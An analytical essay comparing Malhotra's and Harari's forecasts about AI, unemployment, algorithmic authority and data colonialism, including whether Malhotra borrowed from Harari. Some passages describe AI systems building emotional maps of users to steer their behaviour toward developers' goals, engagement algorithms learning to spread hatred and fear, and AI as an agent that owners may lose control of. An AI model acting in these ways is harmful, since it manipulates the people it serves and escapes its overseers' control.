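# Rajiv Malhotra and Yuval Noah Harari on AI, dataism and the useless class

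## The two authors, their books and the evidence of a link

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian, and Rajiv Malhotra is an Indian-American author who worked in computing before he turned to writing about Indian civilization. Both predict that artificial intelligence will leave large numbers of people without paid work and that people will hand more and more of their decisions to algorithms. Harari made this case in *Homo Deus* (2016) and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). Malhotra made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power* (2021), where he focused on India and objected, on Hindu philosophical grounds, to the idea that a human being is a kind of machine. Harari's books came first and sold millions of copies, so readers of Malhotra will wonder how much he took from them.

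### Harari and his two forecasts

Harari took his doctorate at Oxford in 2002, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yuval Noah Harari*, and went on to teach history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His early books were about soldiers, not technology. One covered assassinations, abductions and sabotage in the age of chivalry, according to The Week's *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'* (2025). *Sapiens*, a history of humankind that grew out of his lectures, was published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. New Politics puts the combined sales of *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons* at more than 35 million copies. Harari also has some familiarity with Indian thought, which is relevant to any comparison with Malhotra. He practises Vipassana, a Buddhist form of meditation, every day, and *Looking back at tomorrow*, a review in the Indian magazine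 Pragyata, notes that he dedicated a book to his teacher.

*Homo Deus* is about what humanity might attempt next, now that famine, plague and war kill a smaller share of people than they once did. Harari expects people to try to upgrade themselves, with longer lives and engineered happiness, and he expects the rich to succeed first. Most other people may lose their value. An algorithm doesn't need consciousness to drive a taxi or read a scan, and once it does such things better than a human, employers and armies have little reason to keep the human on. Harari calls the people whom AI leaves without economic or political value the *useless class*, and says they will be unemployable as well as unemployed. In *A Big History of the Future*, Hesketh treats this as central to *Homo Deus*, where a few people become superhuman and the rest live under "non-conscious but highly intelligent algorithms".

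The book's claim about authority starts from *humanism*, by which Harari means the belief that human feelings and choices are the highest source of meaning and authority. A humanist who can't decide whom to marry consults her feelings. But if a company's algorithm predicts her happiness more reliably than she can, she has a reason to consult the algorithm instead. *Algorithmic authority* is the decision-making power that people give to algorithms which seem to know them better than they know themselves. Harari calls the creed that might replace humanism *dataism*. Its followers believe that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's worth is its contribution to data processing. The line "Homo sapiens is an obsolete algorithm", which REDEF quotes from the book, comes from his account of dataism. He describes the creed at length without recommending it, but quotations tend to obscure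 that.

In *21 Lessons* Harari applies the same worries to present-day politics. He grants that new jobs will appear, but doubts that workers who lose their jobs in middle age can retrain, possibly several times. He also fears that computing and biology together will let governments and companies "hack" human beings, meaning predict and steer what they feel. Data would then be the most important asset, and he asks who will own it. That autumn Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, warned that AI would concentrate power in a small elite unless people acted to stop it. He made a version of the argument at Davos in January 2020, in a speech the World Economic Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*. According to its summary, he described a world of wealthy elites and exploited "data colonies".

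### Malhotra and his five battlegrounds

Malhotra came to AI about forty years before Harari did. He arrived in the United States in the early 1970s to take a doctorate in physics and then switched to computer science, as he recalls in an article on his website's *Book Review* page. The introduction to his book, also on his website, describes the AI of his graduate years as writing algorithms for things like chess, when the best program could only just beat an average player. After a corporate career and then several IT companies of his own, he left business in the early 1990s. In 1994 he set up the Infinity Foundation, a nonprofit organization in Princeton that promotes dialogue between Eastern and Western schools of thought. Its first projects included research on consciousness. *Rajiv Malhotra A Brief Biography* (2025), on the same site, reports that the foundation has since made more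 than 400 grants.

In that introduction, he lists the questions he says have occupied him for decades. Is nature only algorithmic, or do some processes, such as "exalted spiritual experiences", escape every algorithm? Can a programmer model human intuition? What would happen to free will if everything turned out to be an algorithm? He wrote this recollection around 2020 and may remember his early interests as neater than they were. But it fits well with his training and the foundation's early projects, through which he could have come to the subject independently of Harari.

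Most of Malhotra's books before the one on AI are about India and its treatment by Western scholars. In writing about AI, he draws on his earlier critique of *Western universalism*, the habit of applying assumptions from Europe's particular history to everyone. He develops this critique in *Being Different*, where he looks at the West from the standpoint of *dharma*, his term for the worldview and ethical order that Hindu, Buddhist, Jain and Sikh traditions share. He later applied it to software, objecting in a 2021 interview with the *Indian Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Law* that algorithms learn about Indian communities from Western studies of India, and so treat what is normal in Europe as normal everywhere. Malhotra first asks which people wrote the rules, whereas Harari usually writes about humankind as a whole.

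*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power* runs to 520 pages. Rupa Publications, its Indian publisher, released it on December 25, 2020, going by the *AI & The Future of Power* page on Malhotra's site, while a notice on NetGalley announced it for January 2021. The later year is the one that reviewers tend to cite. Part one has the title "Algorithm versus Being", and part two applies it to India. Malhotra thinks of society as a set of balances between competing parties, each of which AI upsets; a period of chaos follows, and then a new balance. He sorts the upheaval into five battlegrounds:

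1. **Jobs.** AI makes much blue-collar and white-collar work obsolete faster than workers can retrain, with the worst effects in countries whose schools are poor.
2. **World power.** The United States and China fight for leadership through AI, and other countries risk *digital colonization*, Malhotra's term for dependence on foreign owners of data, algorithms and platforms.
3. **Psychological control.** Companies map people's emotions in order to steer their choices, while the users lose memory, attention and judgement, a decline that Malhotra calls *moronization*.
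4. **The self.** The success of AI strengthens what he calls *biological materialism*, the view that life, mind and consciousness are nothing more than physical processes, and he opposes it from philosophies that put consciousness first.
5. **India's future.** The other four battles meet in a country that he considers overpopulated, badly educated and reliant on American platforms and Chinese hardware.

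A reviewer who also writes a technology column for Forbes had doubts about how well Malhotra understands the technology. The review seems to have come out on LinkedIn on January 26, 2021, based on the *Reviews & Media Coverage* list on Malhotra's website, which reproduces the review, including its criticisms. The reviewer complains that the first chapter begins by "equating machine learning (ML) and AI only with deep learning". Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks, usually on large amounts of data, and AI includes many other methods. The reviewer also rejects Malhotra's description of big data as a foundational concept of the field, since some useful systems learn from small, focused data sets.

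The reviewer's complaint about that chapter is fair, though "novice's confusion" is an odd phrase for someone who studied AI before deep learning existed in anything like its modern form. Malhotra uses "AI" too narrowly when he explains methods, but too broadly when he predicts effects. He then includes quantum computing, semiconductors, nanotechnology, robotics, 5G and more, on the grounds that AI multiplies the force of them all. This does limited damage to his forecasts, which depend mainly on what automation does to people. The reviewer was willing to overlook the narrow usage for much the same reason, and thought the chapters on jobs and world power were the best in the book.

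### Whether Malhotra draws on Harari

No passage is known in which Malhotra mentions Harari or one of his books by name. Harari's name does not appear in *The 5 Battlegrounds*, a long series of excerpts on Malhotra's website that runs from page 70 to page 359 of the book. It is also absent from the 2021 interview with the law journal and from the press report of Malhotra's talk at the ThinkEdu Conclave that year, and web searches found no other page on which he names Harari. Malhotra could still cite Harari in a footnote that the excerpts omit, or in one of the later books on related subjects listed on his site, which include *The Power of Future Machines* (2023) and *The Battle for Consciousness Theory* (2024).

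Malhotra generally names his sources. In the excerpts he credits the economist Lawrence Summers on jobs, Nir Eyal's *Hooked* on addictive design and a United Nations report on the digital economy. In the quotations on Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power Quotes*, he draws at length on Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, for the argument that free online services are a way of taking people's data. He stops naming people where he comes closest to Harari's subjects. He attributes the view that living organisms are mere algorithms to "many technologists and futurists", and the idea of separating work from social status, so that the unemployed could keep their dignity, to "some thinkers". Harari might belong to either group, but so might much of Silicon Valley and most campaigners for a basic income.

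The vagueness is a little surprising, because in *Being Different* Malhotra commends *purva-paksha*, an Indian practice of debate in which a speaker must master the opponent's position before answering it. In the excerpts on the self, he presents a position to oppose without naming an opponent whom readers could look up.

Even where Malhotra doesn't name Harari, his wording may suggest a link. A *close unnamed parallel* is a passage that matches Harari in a distinctive phrase, a list or a sequence of steps, without crediting him. For example, Malhotra writes that machines in some ways know individuals "even better than they know themselves", which is nearly Harari's formula for algorithmic authority. But Malhotra gives his own reasons for the claim (people have no access to their unconscious, and machines have longer memories). He also quotes Zuboff on the gap between what people know and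 what others know about them, so the idea could have come from her.

The best sign that Malhotra had read Harari, or had read someone who had, is a passage on page 225 of Malhotra's book. There he describes what liberalism does in politics, economics, aesthetics, ethics and education: it empowers the voter and the customer, lets people define beauty for themselves, entitles them to pursue happiness as they see it and sets thought free. Harari goes through the same five fields in *Homo Deus*, with a slogan for each, from "the voter knows best" to "think for yourself". Both men then conclude that the technology humanism made possible will bring humanism down. Two authors could reach that conclusion independently, but they are less likely to come up with the same five-part list. The similarity is still only indirect evidence that Malhotra drew on Harari.

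An *idea common to many authors* is a likeness so widespread that it is not evidence of who read whom. For example, Harari spoke of "data colonies" at Davos eleven months before Malhotra's book appeared with its "digital colonies", but the worry was in general circulation, and Malhotra quotes the United Nations report on developing countries caught in a "data trap". Similarly, Harari told The Week in March 2025 that India can't leave AI to the Chinese or the Americans. This sums up Malhotra's fifth battleground, but it doesn't prove that Harari had been reading Malhotra.

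Malhotra had the opportunity to read Harari. He told the law journal in 2021 that he had gone back to update his knowledge of AI about five years earlier, which puts the start of his research at around 2016, the year *Homo Deus* came out in English. Anyone reading about AI and society in those years would have had trouble avoiding Harari. But this is weak evidence of a link, because Malhotra had the same opportunity to read every other popular book on AI from the period.

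Some readers have connected Malhotra's book with Harari's, though Malhotra himself does not. Arun Teja Polcumpally, who reviewed the book as a doctoral student at O. P. Jindal University in India, compares it with both of Harari's. He sees the two men as contradicting each other on whether humans are algorithms, but finds "the same concern" in what they write about liberalism's decline. He cites Malhotra's book page by page and never says that Malhotra mentions Harari. This is weak evidence against a prominent citation, since a reviewer making that comparison would probably have pointed one out. A contributor to a blog hosted by the software company SAP also paired the book with *21 Lessons*, finding Malhotra's more focused on AI and Harari's broader and easier to read. The post shows how one reader compared the two books, but it is not evidence of what Malhotra had read when he wrote his.

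## From the useless class to the unemployable class

Malhotra's *unemployable class* is a narrower idea than Harari's useless class. Malhotra means workers whom automation makes obsolete and nobody can retrain in time, while Harari means people who have also lost their political value.

### Harari's argument

Harari concedes that earlier fears of mass unemployment did not come true. Machines took over manual work, and people moved into jobs that required thinking. In his *Atlantic* essay, he expects a different result this time because AI also does cognitive work, and he knows of no third kind of skill in which humans will always be better.

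A machine can replace a worker by matching only the skills the job requires. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from *Homo Deus*, compares a taxi driver with a hunter-gatherer. The hunter-gatherer had to shape spear points, find edible mushrooms, bandage wounds and help a dozen others bring down a mammoth. Engineers would struggle to build a robot that did all this. The taxi driver does only one thing, and the same is roughly true of a cardiologist. Specialization made people productive, but on Harari's account it also made them easier to replace.

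Harari doubts that people and computers will work in teams for long. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a human with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs became so good that the human partner added nothing. In December 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game in four hours, played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a champion program, winning 28 and drawing 72. Harari expects human partners to become unnecessary in medicine and banking too. But chess suits his case unusually well because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and it doesn't involve customers who would rather deal with a person.

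Harari's doubts about retraining come from the kind of jobs he expects to be available. In a talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he described a farm labourer who moved to a Detroit car factory and a factory worker who became a cashier at Walmart, both going from one low-skill job to another. The cashier's next job might be designing virtual worlds at Google, which is a much harder move at 45 or 50, and ten years later algorithms may be better at that too. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that a useless class might emerge by 2050 partly because people lack the "mental stamina" to keep starting again.

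This step is weaker than the others, because new jobs needn't resemble software engineering. Harari himself told The Week in 2025 that a nurse giving a child an injection will be harder to replace than an investment banker, because she needs social and motor skills as well as intellectual ones. If that is right, care work could employ some of the people who lose office jobs, at least in countries willing to pay for it.

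Harari's numbers are also less reliable than they look. He takes them from a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation, and he reports a 99 percent probability that telemarketers will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. Frey and Osborne estimated whether computers could do the work of an occupation, not how many employers would make the switch.

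The last step in the argument is political. Twentieth-century governments, including dictatorships, paid for schools and vaccinations because they needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers. Armies now rely more on small professional forces and drones, and Harari thinks the civilian economy may follow. Exploited workers can threaten to stop working, but people whom nobody needs cannot, so "it is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation". The technology critic Tristan Harris made the same argument in an interview with Fortune (2026): once a state's income comes almost entirely from AI companies, its citizens "become the useless class". Still, retired people produce little and have great influence in elections. Harari needs to show that people who lose their wages would also lose their influence as voters, and his examples from armies make this plausible but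 do not establish it.

### Malhotra's argument

Malhotra starts from the same history. On pages 83 and 84, reproduced on his website, he discusses the *Luddite fallacy*, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines. Economists usually use the term for the mistaken belief that new machines cause lasting unemployment, but Malhotra uses it for the reassuring reply that technology only changes the nature of jobs. In his account of past automation, an industry needed fewer workers, and the surplus workers moved to other sectors and raised production there. Cheaper goods raised everyone's standard of living, so the Luddites' descendants were better off even though the Luddites themselves had suffered.

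He thinks AI breaks this pattern mainly because it is fast. When farms mechanized, a middle-aged labourer could often stay on the land while his children went to the factory, so the change took generations and schools had time to adjust. Malhotra cites *Labor 2030*, a report by the consultancy Bain & Company, which predicts that automation will displace workers two to three times faster than the earlier shifts out of agriculture and manufacturing did. Many of these workers will be "too young to retire but too old to retrain easily".

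The Bain figure is a forecast, and Malhotra's support for it is weak. He points out that the telephone took 75 years to reach fifty million users and the mobile phone only twelve, but buying a phone is much simpler than reorganizing a company. He offers better evidence in Rupa Publications' *Artificial Intelligence and the Battle for Jobs*, an extract from the book. There he observes that replacing a manual worker means buying and installing a robot, whereas a company can use software almost as soon as it performs well enough. He therefore expects many white-collar workers to suffer more than production-line workers. The extract also lists things that slow automation, such as regulation, habit, and the fact that machines can do only some of the tasks in most jobs.

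On page 87 Malhotra predicts mass unemployment alongside shortages of people with the newest skills, with the middle class almost gone. On page 98 he answers the optimists by arguing that earlier machines didn't replace "judgment, intuition and creativity", but AI is starting to. He expects some human jobs to remain, but fewer and fewer. He asks whether there is any level of human function that AI can't reach, and calls the answers "speculative at best". This is surprisingly cautious for someone who believes that a person is more than an algorithm. Harari is bolder and denies that any such level exists, because he takes organisms to be algorithms.

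So far Malhotra has mostly given a faster version of Harari's argument. His main addition is about where the new jobs will be and who will get them. An economy can create as many jobs as it destroys and still ruin a town, if the factory closes there and the AI company opens on another continent. On page 91, in a passage Banerjea quotes in *AI and the future of Jobs*, Malhotra writes that the shoppers who gain from cheaper goods are scattered around the world, while the people who lose manufacturing work live close together. In the excerpts that begin on page 261, he applies this to India. He says the new jobs will go to young, well-educated people in places like Silicon Valley and Bengaluru, while poorly educated workers, many of them middle-aged, will lose theirs.

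No one has agreed to pay for retraining, either. Malhotra accuses industry leaders of promising it for public relations, without credible funding. This objection is more useful than Harari's worry about stamina, because one can check it against a budget.

Malhotra thinks India is badly placed for this, beginning with its schools. By his figures (p. 299), half of India's fifth-graders can't read a second-grade text, and about two-thirds of the workforce has no more than an eighth-grade education. He also criticizes the software industry, which many Indians regard as the country's great success, as *labour arbitrage* (p. 278 onward). Indian firms hire programmers at Indian salaries, add a margin and sell their time to foreign clients who would pay far more at home. The model works only while Indian wages stay low, and poorer countries can undercut it. He compares the programmers to villagers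 from Bihar who work on a building site in Delhi and earn enough to impress their neighbours at home, but own no part of the building.

### An outsourcing worker in mid-career

A hypothetical 42-year-old in Pune has spent eighteen years testing and maintaining software for an American insurance company. The insurer finds that an AI system can do most of the testing and cancels half the contract.

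Harari argues that a worker is vulnerable if she has learned only one narrow skill. There may be work supervising AI systems or designing new services, but she would have to compete with younger applicants and might need to retrain again at 50. India has less money than a rich country to help her retrain. If enough people end up in her position, the government has less reason to care what happens to them.

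Malhotra would begin with the contract. The insurer owns the software, the Indian outsourcing firm has taken its margin, and she has only her salary. Even if she can learn the new work, the insurer may create the job in Connecticut, or an American company may hire a 24-year-old from an elite Indian institute. Her employer has no obligation to retrain her, since its business was selling cheap labor, which is no longer cheap compared with software.

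Malhotra's version explains more of her situation, including why talent might not protect her. But his school statistics don't describe her. She has a degree and good English, and is better prepared to retrain than most Indian workers, so fixing the schools now would not help her. Malhotra tends not to separate graduates whose good jobs are at risk because of the outsourcing model from the people poor schooling mainly harms, who never had a chance of getting such jobs.

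### The elite and everyone else

On page 250 Malhotra describes where he thinks this leads, which he calls the *crash of civilization*. AI takes over research in the social sciences and produces a new story in which human labour and choice are happily obsolete. People without work accept customized pleasures and let machines run their lives. They become passive, and a small number of "artificially augmented superhumans" become the new elite.

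Harari had already described much the same society in *Homo Deus*, where the "unnecessary people" may fill their days with drugs and computer games while the rich use bioengineering and brain-computer interfaces to turn themselves into a superior caste. Malhotra's passage follows a similar enough sequence to count as a close parallel, though it doesn't name Harari. The idea of drugged masses under an engineered elite goes back at least to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Harari is less certain than Malhotra that the split will happen. He called it "a distant possibility" in 2016, according to *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016), while Malhotra mostly writes that it "will" happen.

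Harari and Malhotra also have different fears about how the elite will treat the majority. Harari fears that the elite will lose interest in the masses and stop paying for their schools and hospitals. In Malhotra's account, the elite still has to feed the masses and keep them content, and does so by making them easier to control. This does not fit easily with his earlier claim that unemployment will lead to unrest that threatens the sovereignty of many nations. He may mean that the unrest comes first and the docility later, since he expects a period of chaos before any new balance.

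Neither man has much faith in income support. Harari thinks it could work inside a rich country such as Sweden, which would probably tax its big companies and pay everyone a basic income. But he can't see the United States taxing Google to support unemployed textile workers in Bangladesh, and told his Carnegie Council audience that anyone who believed this might as well believe in Santa Claus. Malhotra doubts it would work even within one country. On page 98 he calls redistribution through taxes "at best, idealistic", because nobody has explained how to cure the rich of greed.

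This conclusion is hasty, because governments have long taxed rich people who didn't want to pay. Malhotra also supplies a selfish reason for the rich to agree. On page 94 he predicts that mass unemployment will leave factories idle because too few people can afford the goods. If that happens, the owners will need customers with money. But in a later interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harari suggested that capitalism "doesn't necessarily need people", since companies run by AI could buy from and sell to one another.

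Harari returned to income support in August 2026, in an interview with *The Economist*. In *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a translation by the Russian state outlet ИноСМИ, he discusses Elon Musk's proposal that governments send cheques to everyone who loses a job to AI. Musk expects AI to produce so much that prices fall. Harari repeats his Bangladesh objection, asking why, in that case, Musk also wants to save money by cutting aid to Africa.

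Malhotra and Harari disagree more sharply about whether to separate social status from work. Malhotra treats the proposal as part of the crash, a way to make people comfortable with being unnecessary. Harari takes it seriously. In *21 Lessons* he gives the example of ultra-Orthodox men in Israel, many of whom study scripture all their lives instead of taking jobs, and who report high satisfaction with life despite being poor. Their study is demanding and their community honours it, unlike the sedated leisure Malhotra describes. Their example shows that people without paid work need not be passive, though it doesn't show that a whole society could live this way, since their wives often work and the state helps to support them.

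### What has happened to jobs so far

Harari set his forecast for 2050, so it can't have failed yet. Malhotra wrote of the "imminent future" and relied on a report about the 2020s, so his forecast is easier to test. Researchers testing it would have to distinguish slower hiring from permanent unemployability. When companies stop recruiting, young people wait longer for a first job and may recover when business improves. To show that an unemployable class exists, researchers would have to follow displaced workers for years and find that they couldn't get back into decent work even after training.

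India's software industry offers some support for Malhotra. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest outsourcing company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 people, some 2 percent of its staff, mostly from middle and senior grades. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that productivity gains from AI were the cause. Malhotra was worried about experienced employees like these, whose skills no longer fit. But the industry as a whole was still growing. Nasscom, its trade association, put total employment at 5.8 million in March 2025, a net gain of about 126,000 jobs over the year. Three years earlier, in the boom after the pandemic, the gain had been about 450,000. Weak foreign demand explains part of the slowdown.

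In the United States, the early job losses have been among young workers, a group that neither Malhotra nor Harari singled out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by more than a tenth since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Malhotra had predicted that the young would get the new jobs and the middle-aged would lose the old ones. The study measured how many people were employed in these jobs, not whether the young people missing from them found other careers, and it could not rule out every other cause.

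Some economists expect far fewer job losses than in either forecast. In Lichtenberg's (2026) interview, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Cowen rejects the prediction of mass unemployment and thinks the hard part will be adjusting to a new reality. The evidence from 2025 fits his view at least as well as it fits Malhotra's. But that evidence is early, the technology has kept improving, and a hiring freeze could be the start of larger job losses.

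Harari's remarks about jobs have become more urgent and less specific. In March 2025 he told The Week that someone trained only to write code would have no job in 10 or 20 years. At Davos in January 2026, in a speech transcribed from the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compared AI systems to immigrants who "will take many human jobs", then spent far more time on religion, language and whether to give AI legal rights. In the Singju Post interview, published in February 2026, he warned that coders might not be needed in five years. He added that nobody knows what the job market will look like by then, and advised a 25-year-old in India to develop a wide range of intellectual, social and physical skills.

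## Who decides when algorithms know people better

A worker who loses her job to software still decides whom to marry and how to vote. Harari and Malhotra both expect people to hand many of these decisions to algorithms too, mostly without being forced, but they disagree about who will hold the power afterwards.

### From gods to feelings to algorithms

Harari says that for thousands of years people looked for authority above the clouds, and popes and kings passed down what God wanted. Over the last two or three centuries, humanists gave that authority to human feelings, so voters' feelings decided elections and customers' feelings decided what shops sold. In Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, Harari argues that authority is now moving back to the clouds, this time the computing clouds owned by Google and Microsoft.

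In *A Future Without Free Will*, a set of excerpts from *21 Lessons*, Harari treats free will as an illusion, but one that was harmless until recently. He thinks feelings are biochemical processes, which in the past nobody outside a person could observe. The KGB could spy on a man every minute and still not understand his desires better than he did. "Follow your heart" was therefore good practical advice, but the reason for it disappears once a company can understand people's desires better than they do. In *The Rise of Data Religion*, the abstract of a talk at Cambridge, Harari reports that Dataists go further and believe elections and free markets will then be as obsolete as rain dances.

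In a conversation at Stanford with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, moderated by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, Harari said an algorithm only has to know people better than they know themselves. Most people don't know themselves well, he said, so it doesn't have to be very good. For example, he realized he was gay at 21, after years of missing what he now thinks were obvious signs, and he believes even a very stupid AI would have noticed when he was a teenager. Li wasn't so sure. Harari also asked what would happen if the algorithm shared its finding with advertisers or a government but not with the boy.

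This example illustrates prediction better than authority, because a teenager who learned such a thing from an algorithm would still have to decide whom to tell and how to live. With a choice like marriage, nobody can check the algorithm's advice against the marriage that didn't happen. Harari partly concedes the point. He told Noema there was a good chance that the wisdom of algorithms would be just a myth, but that people would believe it and hand over authority anyway. If so, authority can shift to algorithms without any gain in knowledge. A bank that refuses a loan "because the algorithm said no" has already let the algorithm decide, and the applicant can't find out whether it was right. Harari adds that she can't start a political movement if the algorithm turned her down for something peculiar to her rather than for her sex or religion.

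### The hacking formula

Harari summarizes the argument in a formula, B × C × D = HH. Biological knowledge (B) multiplied by computing power (C) multiplied by data (D) equals the ability to hack humans (HH). He wrote the right-hand side as "ahh!" in *21 Lessons* and as "AHH!" at Davos, which suggests that the formula shouldn't be taken too seriously as mathematics.

Harari's formula, which multiplies biological knowledge, computing power and data, is a slogan rather than a measurement, since he gives no units for biological knowledge and no way to tell whether one government can hack people twice as well as another. Because the factors are multiplied rather than added, the result is close to zero if any one of them is. The KGB had plenty of data from informers, but too little biological knowledge and computing power to hack anyone in Harari's sense. The same idea supports his main proposal,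 which is to restrict data by regulating who owns it. He said at Stanford that nobody is going to stop research in biology or computer science, which leaves data as the factor to restrict. He admitted that this is difficult too, since people have thousands of years of practice in owning land and very little in owning data.

Li thought AI was much weaker than the discussion assumed, and she could not estimate how many decades it would need to catch up. She also thought Harari had left out the rest of society. Laws, moral codes and international cooperation have so far kept people from using dangerous technologies as badly as they might have. AI has improved so fast since then that her doubt about its capability is now much less convincing. Her objection about society is still persuasive, because the formula has no term for courts, regulators or rival companies, which all affect what anyone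 can do with data.

Biology is an important part of Harari's argument about algorithms. He told Li that he was happy for AI experts to talk to philosophers but feared the moment they talked to biologists, because sensors could then collect data straight from people's hearts and brains. At Davos, he imagined North Koreans wearing biometric bracelets while listening to the leader on the radio. The state would know if they were angry, even if they clapped and smiled. He expects people in freer countries to accept the sensors for the sake of their health.

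### From a map of the emotions to life on autopilot

Malhotra uses the same verb as Harari. "AI has managed to hack human psychology," he writes in a passage on Goodreads. The word was common among writers on technology, so it is weak evidence of borrowing, and Malhotra thinks the hacking has already happened, while Harari mostly expects it soon. Malhotra's version also needs less biology. In a June 2021 article for the *Indian Defence Review*, reproduced in Rajiv Malhotra's website's *AI & The Future of Power, Battlegrounds*, he describes five stages of emotional engagement:

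1. The system learns about a user's emotions and builds a model of her likely responses.
2. It establishes an emotional relationship that she learns to trust.
3. It offers her personal advice, starting with gentle and harmless suggestions.
4. It gives her a mechanical form of companionship that seems human.
5. It steers her behaviour towards ends that its developers have chosen.

Much of this relies on ordinary record-keeping. In his book, Malhotra describes software that interrupts people with pop-up messages while they read, records which messages distract each person, and adds the results to a map of that person's psychology (p. 165). One user may be open to flattery and another to alarming news. Once people have built friendships and conversations on a platform, they find it hard to leave and start again elsewhere (p. 168).

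Malhotra described artificial companionship more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and this part has held up well, since many people now talk to chatbots as friends or partners. Control over behaviour is harder to establish, because someone who knows what upsets a voter may still be unable to change her vote. As evidence that such manipulation works, Malhotra says the Russians hacked the 2016 American election using Facebook and the British firm Cambridge Analytica. He conflates two separate affairs, and researchers have not shown that either changed the result.

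Malhotra thinks the convenience also weakens people's own abilities, through moronization (p. 161). They stop remembering things that they can look up, while likes and followers inflate their egos. He calls the contented victims "happy morons" (p. 177) and compares the process to outsourcing, where the supplier learns more about the client's affairs and the client becomes more dependent. It leads to life on autopilot (p. 168), in which consumers and voters make very few free choices and are rewarded for living that way. In 2021 he told an Indian audience that the perfect moron lets Netflix pick his films and a network pick his dates, according to a news report in *AI & The Future of Power, Book review* on Malhotra's website.

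Harari had described a similar decline in *21 Lessons*. He wrote that people who rely on Google lose the ability to search for information themselves and may end up like a pilot with vertigo, who has to ignore his senses and trust the machinery. But Malhotra could have found the idea in many places, since the writer Nicholas Carr had asked in 2008 whether Google was making people stupid. Malhotra also claims more than he supports, because someone who looks up a phone number instead of memorizing it has changed a habit, and on page 161 he cites no measurement showing that her memory has got worse.

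Malhotra calls the object of this trust *Google-devata* (p. 320), from the Sanskrit word for a deity. In his account, people feel grateful for free services as if for a god's generosity, take pride in mastering the rituals of asking, and accept the answers as truth. Harari makes a very similar point when he remarks that people now ask Google instead of God. But in Harari's history, God lost his authority to human feelings long before algorithms arrived, whereas Malhotra worries mostly that gurus and traditional texts are losing theirs now. Malhotra's position is not quite consistent, because he also complains that Indians hand over responsibility to gurus, parents and public icons, which makes them vulnerable to the promise that a machine will look after them (p. 344). If deference to gurus prepared people to trust Google, it is doubtful that more deference would solve the problem.

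### Owners and agents

Malhotra focuses on who owns the algorithms. He argues on page 324 that AI amplifies the values its makers build into it. In the systems Indians use, these are the values of American company owners or the Chinese government. Some are built in deliberately, and others come from the training material. Malhotra gives Wikipedia as an example in *A Dharma Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 article from AI and Faith. Developers train algorithms on Wikipedia because they assume that the whole public writes it on equal terms. But he says some editors have more privileges than others, and many entries on Indian religions rely on colonial *Indology*, the study of India that Europeans developed while they ruled the country.

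His clearest case is the swastika. Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs revere it as a sign of good fortune, and in India it appears on shops, trucks and matchboxes. A system trained mostly on Western writing associates it with fascism, so a platform may ban a harmless post. Indian training material would help correct that mistake.

Malhotra's other example is weaker. He objects that algorithms learn from their training texts that Aryans invaded India and brought Sanskrit with them, a theory he says no scientific evidence supports. He is right that *arya* meant "noble" and that Europeans turned it into the name of a race. But geneticists have found that people from the Eurasian steppe moved into South Asia in the second millennium BCE, and most historical linguists think they brought an early form of Sanskrit. An algorithm that learned only from writers who agree with Malhotra would probably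 get this history wrong.

Indian owners would also have biases. Malhotra says people often ask him which version of Hindu dharma he wants to promote, and he worries that someone could train algorithms on rival texts to divide Hindus. He proposes basing Indian AI platforms on a shared Indian "grand narrative" (p. 324). He suggests that spreading this narrative, along with widespread law enforcement, could make AI a force for national stability (p. 359). An Indian who disagrees with the narrative might feel no freer under it than under Google. Harari is the better guide here because he fears governments with such tools at least as much as companies.

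Harari's recent work focuses more on the machine than on its owner. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Gardels interviewed him about *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks. Harari argued that a printing press is a tool because a human decides what to print, while AI is an *agent* because it can make such decisions itself. His evidence is that social media algorithms, told to keep people on the site for longer, discovered that hatred and fear did this best, although nobody at Facebook or YouTube had asked for hatred. In London in October 2026, Harari repeated that AIs are agents but added that humans are still in control for now, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

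The story about social media supports Malhotra too. The algorithms found the method, but executives chose the goal, made money from the result and could have changed the goal once they saw what was happening. Calling the system an agent helps to explain why its owners were surprised, but it doesn't excuse them. Malhotra accepts that owners don't fully understand their systems. He told the law journal in 2021 that training a machine is like bringing up a child, with so many influences that it is hard to say who trained it, and that nobody can explain exactly how the machine reached a decision. He pays much less attention to the possibility that owners will lose control altogether. If Harari is right about that possibility, Indian ownership of the algorithms would not make them safe.

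### Data colonies and digital colonization

Both men extend the argument from people to countries. In his Davos speech, Harari asked his audience to imagine that somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knew the medical history, affairs and corrupt dealings of every politician, judge and journalist in their country. He asked whether that country would still be independent or would be a data colony, and said that a foreign power with that much data wouldn't need to send soldiers to control it. Malhotra has the same fear about India, and writes on page 349 that the United States and China may already be able to blackmail its leaders.

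Both writers also use the industrial revolution as a precedent for AI. Harari says it allowed Britain and Japan to conquer and exploit other countries, and Malhotra compares China's rise through AI to Britain's through industry (p. 106). They may share a source, since the United Nations report that Malhotra quotes came out in 2019, before Harari's speech. According to the report, the United States and China accounted for 90 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms.

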